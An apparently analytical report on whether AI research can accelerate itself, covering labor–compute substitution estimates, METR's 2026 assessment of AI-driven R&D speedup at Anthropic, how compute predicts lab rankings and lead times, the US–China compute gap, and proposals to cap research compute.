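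The data can't support either estimate with much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Any other constant ratio would give the same results, even one as high as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which puts experiments at about nine times the compute of the final runs. But the ratio may have changed over time. Assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of frontier experiments constant by definition, so the −0.10 estimate comes partly from the assumption, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many wages come from job postings and salary websites.

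The frontier version leaves one way for AI researchers to make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments to large models, and a constant level of this skill doesn't change the result. But if AI researchers became steadily better at it than people, a lab could learn more each year from the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show whether AI will develop that research judgment, because the data come from before AI did much research.

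### The strength of the loop in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote a year later with Cunningham and others, does not need the elasticity because it measures the whole loop at its current strength. It multiplies three quantities: the return to research, how much a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to a lab's research effort, and how many points the lab gains from more effective compute. The paper puts the last at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, or about 15 for a tenfold increase. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in chips or staff.

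They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The product then passes 1 if each additional index point makes a lab's research about 15% more productive. At that rate, 15% more research effort eventually raises efficiency by 15%, which adds one more index point, so each point leads to another.

The recent record falls short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At the time, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated, and individual productivity gains usually add less to a lab's research as a whole.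 They conclude that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over that period but was getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on the disputed pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the same formula gives a return of 2.1 and a threshold of 7%, which 9% would exceed. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year once the effect of larger training runs is removed, the return is 0.37 and the threshold is over 40%. The slower rate may be the better guide if the stock of chips stops growing. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since labs began to run AI agents in large numbers, which would also lower the return.

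An acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each step uses half of the compute. If AI cuts one step's compute to a tenth, the total falls to 55%, a gain of 1.8 times. Eliminating that step's compute entirely would give a twofold gain at most. Some improvements also have a natural limit, such as software that brings chips closer to their peak speed. The researchers expect temporary accelerations, mostly in work where checking an answer takes little compute, such as making models faster to run. Designing a new kind of model is harder to automate because a real test of the design takes a lot of compute.

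They also add revenue to the loop, since a better model earns more money, which the lab spends on chips. Self-sustaining acceleration needs a total of 1, and with the 9% figure the research loop supplies a little under 0.6. By their formula, an increase of less than 7% per index point in a lab's income, and so in the compute it buys, would be enough to supply the rest. That assumes the lab's purchases don't drive up the price of chips. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for an explosion on fixed hardware, but a lab can meet it only by getting more hardware.

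### How labs divide their compute

AI systems that do research use chips that could otherwise go to experiments, final training runs or customers. According to Epoch AI's figures, about two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to experiments and other research, excluding final training runs, and almost none of that was spent on running AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI systems that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been below 1% in January, but the announcement doesn't give its size in July. OpenAI could have used the same chips for experiments, so the increase shows how much it valued the additional labor.

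Lab budgets offer some evidence about the trade-off between people and chips. If a lab spends its money well, an input's share of its research budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab gets 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a weight of a third on labor, ten times as many researchers would make research 2.2 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times if labor and chips had equal weights.

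They found no public figures on how much labs spend to run AI for research, and they ask companies to provide these figures. A direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

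### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of AI speeding up a lab's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic let METR examine its internal benchmark scores, pretraining and reinforcement learning efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

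METR used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Claude models' scores rose before and after October 2025, including three models that Anthropic hadn't released. Since that month, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The old pace already reflected an earlier speedup in the whole field, which Epoch AI dates to about March 2024, when METR's baseline starts.

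*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and that the acceleration falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Overall, METR judges the acceleration to be twofold, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

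METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because it thought diminishing returns would require Anthropic to increase other inputs remarkably fast to achieve one. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, couldn't have sustained it for so long.

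People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the 15% rule, a doubling would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the newer model were less than about 4.5 index points better than Mythos 5. If labor is only half of research effort, that limit falls to a little over 2 points. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

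METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this, since its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. It also notes that the acceleration may be overstated, because the index favors tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, the index has sometimes understated growth in models' practical capabilities, and some growth rates had risen further in the most recent months.

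Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it might have wanted investors to hear that its research was accelerating. Yet METR also concluded, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that Anthropic's public risk report in August had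 understated the acceleration.

### What caused the speedup

The finding weakens the claim that the scale of training determines the pace of progress, because Anthropic doubled its rate of progress while its training compute grew no faster than before. A forecast based on training compute alone would have missed the change.

It is less clear that this was a case of labor making up for a shortage of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if compute keeps its old growth rate, efficiency must grow more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The factor depends on how much efficiency contributed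 to begin with. It is about 3.5 if compute was growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and about 2.7 if efficiency was growing tenfold.

Researchers also need experiments, so their own speedup must be even larger. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights on labor and compute, tripling the pace of research on the same experiment compute takes nine times the labor. Because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times the labor. Faster research also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so Cotra thinks the figure may now be about 10. This agrees with the staff polls, though both numbers are rough.

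Cotra imagines a researcher who does ten days of work each calendar day. Hiring nine colleagues for each researcher would achieve less, because people have to coordinate. The amount of code produced is a poor measure of either kind of gain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated in July from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day that researchers' output had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model, and only Claude checked the mathematics.

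If Cotra's account is right, it is evidence about the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. With equal weights on the two and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor could make research more than twice as fast. With an elasticity near 0, more labor would hardly speed research up. A speedup of 2.5 to 3 times from labor alone would rule out both values and make the estimate of 2.58 look closer to the truth than the estimate of −0.10.

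Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) disputes the premise that labor alone caused the acceleration, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause but not faster growth in research compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, each has more ideas to test, and a sensible lab gives them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, if AI makes researchers four times as productive, research goes four times as fast when the lab also gives them four times the compute, but only 2.1 times as fast on the same chips.

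On this account, the 80% that METR credits to AI splits into 44 percentage points for AI labor and 36 for research compute, and the remaining 20% still has other causes. This split fits the interviews well. An Anthropic researcher told METR that the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

Tadepalli inferred the increase in research compute from what a lab ought to do. Chips for research have to come from customers, training or new purchases, and the cost of moving them may rise steeply. Tadepalli calculates that AI labor would get its full 80% back only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips, but for that to have the same effect, it would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment over a whole year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, since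 labs think constantly about how to allocate compute.

METR's unredacted report probably shows whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, because the investigators saw Anthropic's spending on AI agents and several measures of its compute. The public version doesn't settle the question, and it doesn't describe a lab with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, so even if AI labor caused most of the acceleration, it did so while the company was adding hardware quickly. Any claim that the acceleration would continue without those additions is still a forecast.

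### Running the researchers takes chips

Automation can help a lab that is short of chips only so much, because automated researchers run on chips too. Suppose one lab has three times as many chips as another, and both have fully automated their research with equally good models. The larger lab runs three times as many automated researchers and three times as many experiments, so its research effort is three times the smaller lab's, however easily researchers can substitute for experiments.

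The smaller lab can make up part of the difference with better AI researchers. If its models did the same work with a third of the compute, it would have as many researchers as the larger lab but still only a third of the experiments. With researchers and experiments weighted equally, its research effort would rise from 33% of the larger lab's to 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, 58% at 1 and 62% at 2. It could catch up by learning three times as much from each experiment. If the elasticity is high enough, it could also catch up by having more researchers than its rival, three times as many at an elasticity of 1 or about twice as many at 2. At 0.5, no number of researchers would close the gap, and near 0, adding more wouldn't help at all.

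The AI Futures Project's proposal to slow AI by moving compute out of research relies on the same limit. Larsen and Dean expect a one-year delay from capping research at 15% of compute, but the delay depends on what the cap covers. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in capability research. If the cap covers both experiments and AI researchers, and AI does all the research, research effort falls to 23% of its former level whatever the elasticity. If the cap doesn't limit how many AI researchers a lab can run, effort falls to 38% at an elasticity of 0.5, 48% at 1 and 55% at 2.

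A cap on research compute therefore depends on inspectors being able to tell AI systems doing research from those serving customers, though both may run on the same chips and the same model. It also depends on better methods not soon undoing the cut. If models became three times cheaper to run each year, a capped lab could run as many AI researchers as before after about 16 months, even with no new chips. Research would recover more slowly than the number of researchers, because the cap would slow those improvements and experiments would remain scarce. If Tadepalli is right that research compute caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, such a cap would have a larger effect than one on the size of training runs, which would not have limited that compute.

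## Whether those with the most compute lead, and how long leads last

If automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips, the labs with the most chips should lead. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. As a rough check, the table compares those estimates with the Epoch Capabilities Index score of the best public model each lab had by mid-June 2026.

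| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Best public model | Index score | Lag that compute predicts | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | none | none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
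| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 4.5 months | 8.5 months |

The predicted lag comes from the earlier formula for closing a gap, assuming effective compute grows fifteenfold a year at every lab. The lag at release is the time since some lab first released a model that scored at least as high.

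Ranking the five labs by compute gives the same order as ranking them by score, except that Google and Anthropic swap places. Only five of the 120 possible rankings match the compute ranking at least this closely. The data are too imprecise to support such a close match in months, though. The ranges for compute overlap, and Fable 5's index score could be anywhere from 158 to 169, a range equal to about eight months of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Measuring the lag at release also makes Google look better, because its best model was four months old by mid-June.

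OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute, which corresponds to a predicted lead of less than two months. OpenAI released new flagship models every seven to twelve weeks that winter and spring, so the order of the top labs at any time depends heavily on who released last. A compute ratio of 1.5 shouldn't show up clearly in the rankings, though a fivefold or tenfold ratio should.

### Anthropic level with OpenAI on less compute

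Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years, so every figure for Anthropic comes from outside the company, including the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to investors. Epoch AI checked that figure against other evidence, such as Anthropic's use of Amazon chips equivalent to half a million H100s at one campus in Indiana. It concluded that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s in total.

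Anthropic trailed OpenAI by more in spending than in electrical capacity. Its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, while its capacity at the end of 2025 was about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI found the spending ratio surprisingly low and suggested that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply late in 2025. Anthropic also uses many chips that are cheap for the computing power they provide.

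Neither figure includes the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to run the two labs' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips would add roughly 25% to each lab's total, which would leave the ratio between the labs about the same. It is debatable whether they should be counted. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

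Anthropic has taken first place with less compute twice. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the Epoch index in June 2024, a year in which Anthropic spent well under half as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. ProPakistani reports that Fable 5 regained the lead in June 2026, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, though Epoch AI's revised scores now show a tie. Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered, above all in coding agents. It attributes this partly to OpenAI's lack of focus, citing plans for video, wearable devices and a social network. By May, it described the contest as too close to call.

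Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from the spring that investor demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after the company "spent ferociously on compute" while Anthropic had shown spending discipline.

Anthropic then began spending much more on compute. It spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was on course for $6 billion in the second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will have spent about $29 billion in 2026. That would be 58% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend, up from just over 40% the year before. In some outside forecasts, both companies end 2026 with 5 to 6 gigawatts.

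The November standings are consistent with the two leading labs having nearly equal compute. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of the index, and Epoch AI's newsletter gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. (Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method that month, so the June scores aren't strictly comparable.) But Anthropic had strong models first, then revenue that more than tripled in a quarter, and then the chips, so the fact that the two leading labs now have the most compute doesn't show that compute put them in the lead.

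### Chips that the parent company uses for something else

The most puzzling cases appear when companies are ranked by the compute they own. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total and nearly three times what OpenAI used. Meta owned about 2.3 million, also more than OpenAI used, but neither Google nor Meta had the leading model that spring.

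Comparing only the labs removes much of the puzzle. Google assigns about half of its AI computing capacity to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and serves Gemini models to companies. DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as video recommendation. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind gets slightly less than half of Google's total, which would put it about level with OpenAI. Its range for DeepMind, 1 million to 2.5 million, is too wide to tell which lab had more.

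Google's failure is also less clear than it seemed in May, when Second Thoughts called it the most surprising disappointment and cited an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines results on knowledge work, coding and science. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Fable 5.2 took first place on the index in November with a score of 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

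Meta is a better example of a company whose chips did not produce a leading model. By outside estimates, it split its AI chips in mid-2025 about evenly between frontier models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Half of Meta's chips was still more than SpaceXAI had, and Second Thoughts blamed Meta's lack of a cutting-edge model on dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. Late in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg changed course, offering top researchers enormous pay packages and promising the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

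The first major result, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored about the same as OpenAI's best model of the previous December. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 had 48 points on the Artificial Analysis index, five behind the leaders, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. That was one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led Epoch AI's index in July. In about a year, Meta went from the margins to within a few months of the leading models. Its chips were probably necessary, but it already had plenty before the change. It added people and decided to use the hardware for frontier models.

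### xAI's chips and Anthropic's customers

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates. GPT-5 appeared a month later and scored three points higher. That November, the Chinese lab Moonshot came within about a point of Grok 4 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on less than a hundredth of the compute.

Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even if its estimate for Grok 4 were three times too high, the run would still have been more than twice as large as GPT-5's. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. OpenAI also had a head start of several months on reasoning models.

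xAI ranked first of the five labs by the size of its final run but last by total compute, and total compute was the better predictor here. That makes sense if most of a lab's progress comes from the experiments before the final run, since a giant run with mediocre methods produces a mediocre model.

In May 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone equaled half the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of Anthropic's total. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and Second Thoughts argues that xAI couldn't make use of the site. xAI rented out the chips because they were worth more to Anthropic, which had better models. SpaceXAI has since rented capacity to Google too.

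Deals like this make compute and capability correlate even though the compute didn't cause the capability. They also widen the gap between who owns compute and who uses it, because the lab at the bottom of the table now owns the world's largest data center.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI's later leads were shorter than GPT-4's even though its computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years after the end of 2023, which is evidence against the idea that a large and growing stock of chips lengthens a lab's lead.

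Counting by model exaggerates the turnover, however, because a lab's new model can overtake its own previous one. On Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on November 18, 2025, and held it for 23 days. OpenAI then led for six months with a series of models, none of which stayed first for more than eight weeks, until Fable 5 tied it on June 9, 2026.

Its margin didn't grow in that time. It went up and down with the release calendar:

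| Date | OpenAI's best score | Anthropic's best score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | 149.6 | 5.1 |
| February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 155.6 | 0.3 |
| March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | 155.6 | 2.4 |
| April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | 156.3 | 5.0 |
| June 9, 2026 | 161.3 | 161.0 | 0.3 |

These scores cover only models on public sale, and labs don't sell everything they have. Part of OpenAI's five-point margin in April may reflect Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos for selected partners. The same problem arose in November, when METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic referred to a newer internal model than the one Anthropic was releasing, as thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR had also tested an early version of the released model that was stronger at AI research than the final one. A ranking of public models shows roughly where each lab stood weeks or months earlier,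 and the delay differs from lab to lab.

A measured lead can also change when the benchmark does. In September, Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week to keep up with the models. GPT-6 Astra initially trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 61 to 66. Four days later, after the firm had dropped a science test that models had mastered and added new criteria, the scores were 55 and 57. Three days after that, both models scored 53, though neither had changed. At that score, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, a difference that might matter more to a buyer than the ranking.

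### The United States and China

The pattern is much clearer between countries. Every model that has led the Epoch index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, and Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The size of the American advantage in compute depends on what one compares. The table gives four published ratios and the lag each would produce, using the same formula as before.

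| Comparison | Ratio | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| A leading American lab with its Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 3.5 | 6 months |
| All American AI compute with all Chinese (Parrack) | 9 | 10 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 with that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined (Epoch AI) | more than 10 | more than 10 months |
| Compute for training AI models (Institute for Progress) | 16 | 12 months |

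The estimated effect of distillation depends on which compute ratio is right. A seven-month lag corresponds to a fivefold gap in effective compute. If Parrack's ratio of 3.5 is right, hardware accounts for nearly all of the lag, and distillation may have contributed little. If the ratio is 16, Chinese labs have made up a good part of the gap through distillation and better methods, which together would have to be worth a factor of about three. The Institute for Progress takes the second view and credits distillation with halving the American lead. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the institute puts the present lead at 6.5 months.

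Estimates of China's total compute are uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two colleagues estimated it independently in spring 2026. One added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud rentals and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated the workloads that Chinese AI has to run and got 2.8 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second method found a need for only about 558,000 H100-equivalents and reached 2.8 million by guessing that 20% of the fleet is working at any moment. The author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

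By October, the Institute for Progress had a larger estimate of China's computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives it as 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about a million in foreign data centers. This estimate can be consistent with the nine-to-one ratio. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and total capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, which makes roughly 43 million by October. If the United States held three quarters of that, it had about seven times as much as China, or nine times as much if China's total excludes the chips it rents abroad.

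Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the same gap at the scale of a single data center. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling units to estimate the power capacity of the site, one of China's largest. The estimate was about 286 megawatts across four buildings, three of them already running, compared with 304 megawatts for the substation and 230 for the backup generators. From Huawei's sales, Epoch AI then estimated that the site had about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of Colossus 2 by Epoch AI's comparison, and closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has reached 1.5 million H100 equivalents. The obstacle is the chips rather than electricity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt, so a Chinese site with the same power would get only 40% of the output.

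Yet 81,000 H100-equivalents is a lot for a single training run. At a quarter of peak speed, Horinger could complete a run the size of GPT-5's in about five and a half weeks and one the size of Grok 4's in nine or ten months. If Huawei's chips worked well enough together, one site of this size could have trained a leading model of 2025, though not while also running the experiments behind it and serving customers.

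### DeepSeek and the measured lags

DeepSeek-R1 is the usual example of a model that competed with rivals trained on more compute. Epoch AI estimates that o1 took ten times as much compute to train as R1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the training that followed. If OpenAI used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, the ratio was larger. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and Heffernan notes that it trailed the top American models by only 5 points on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

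DeepSeek's later models have been further behind. The following comparisons use Epoch AI's scores and its estimates of training compute:

| DeepSeek model | Training compute | Score | American model with a similar score | Time between the releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146.6 | o3, 147.1 | 7.5 months |
| V4 Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 149.7 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 8.5 months |

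DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute, but it came out the day after GPT-5.5, which scored nine points higher. The best Chinese models were closer to the frontier than DeepSeek's. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, which was then six months old.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have lagged by four months since January 2026, up from three months in 2025. The gap on the index grew from about 7 points to 8. This could be the start of a trend or noise, since one well-timed release can move the average by a month.

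The size of the gap depends on the test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Moonshot's open Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, four points behind the leader and one ahead of the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.8. But a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest American models in cybersecurity.

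In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 points on Arena and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Reports often call this a 2.7% gap, but the percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A 39-point difference means that voters preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini by the same margin, and few people would call those two models equal. Qian argues that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, and that claims that China is catching up are based on other things, such as its strength in electricity.

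### Rank, threshold or constant gap

Three explanations each fit part of this record. The simplest is that compute determines the ranking. This holds between countries and roughly holds among the five American labs, provided that we count the compute each lab uses rather than what its parent company owns. But it doesn't reliably predict which lab comes first. Anthropic tied or passed OpenAI with about two thirds as many chips, and xAI finished last of the five soon after the largest known training run. The record still supports a looser claim, that a lab with far less compute than another trails it by several months, while small differences have no discernible effect. Even then, success may partly explain compute rather than the reverse, since Anthropic got its chips after it succeeded.

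Another explanation is that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to compete for the lead, and skill decides the order among the labs that have it. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held first place since November 2025, and all three had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Meta and xAI also had enough compute to compete but got weaker results from it. However, nobody measures skill separately, so "skill" can end up meaning whatever compute doesn't explain. There is also no visible threshold, since DeepSeek and Moonshot work with far less compute and have fallen only six to nine months behind the leaders. The minimum would also have to rise every year, because a million H100-equivalents was about ten times OpenAI's stock in 2023.

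Ho prefers the third explanation, that the lag between American and Chinese models has stayed about the same because the ratio of their compute has. He offers it only as a weak guess, because the gap in training compute has grown somewhat, he has too little data on total budgets, and every lab was working out how to build reasoning models during the same years, which changed scores for reasons unrelated to chips. The record so far can do little to confirm or refute his explanation. The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so even a 50% larger compute gap would add less than two months, while the measured lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

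Public data on Chinese labs are even thinner. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only American developers, the part of the industry its researchers know best. The spending comparison with MiniMax and Z.ai also leaves out ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which have far more money.

The same logarithm gives reason to doubt claims of longer leads. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off smuggling, remote access and distillation. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year on both sides, a 12-month lead requires a 15-fold ratio, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate for training compute, and a 24-month lead requires a 225-fold ratio. The United States could reach a 24-month lead only if Chinese labs also stopped learning American methods, or if AI systems sped up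 research much more in American labs than in Chinese ones. Ho thinks the second could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

These explanations should be easier to tell apart over the coming year than they have been over the last three. The Institute for Progress expects China's compute to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, a little under double its present total, while the world's stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year. China's domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China's usable domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. If the lag depends on the ratio of compute, it should start to lengthen, though slowly.

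New American chip controls are a stronger test. According to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. Losing both entirely would leave Chinese labs with about 55% of their current compute and, by the formula, add less than three months to their lag.

If labs need a minimum amount of compute to compete, the damage would vary much more between Chinese labs. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and other income, although Tencent's president has already said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have neither and must keep releasing models to raise money, so one or more of them might stop competing altogether. Early in 2026, Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, said that the gap with American AI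 might be widening. But in June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 after the average lag of seven months would do so in January 2027.

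## Who controls the infrastructure, and whether control brings more of it

In June 2026, Anthropic tied OpenAI for the best public model while renting nearly all of its chips, some of them from a competitor. A lab can lead without owning infrastructure as long as an owner will rent to it. Whether it can rent depends on companies and governments all along the supply chain, from chip design to a data center's grid connection.

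### From chip design to the power grid

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier labs use. *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure* (Capri, 2026) puts its share of the market for GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, at roughly 85%. Customers are also tied to Nvidia by CUDA, the software platform on which developers build most AI programs, because they have to adapt their code to switch to other chips. The main alternatives are Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs. Anthropic uses all of these alongside Nvidia's chips, and *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) reports that it wrote its own software to divide work among them. A smaller lab may not have enough engineers to do the same.

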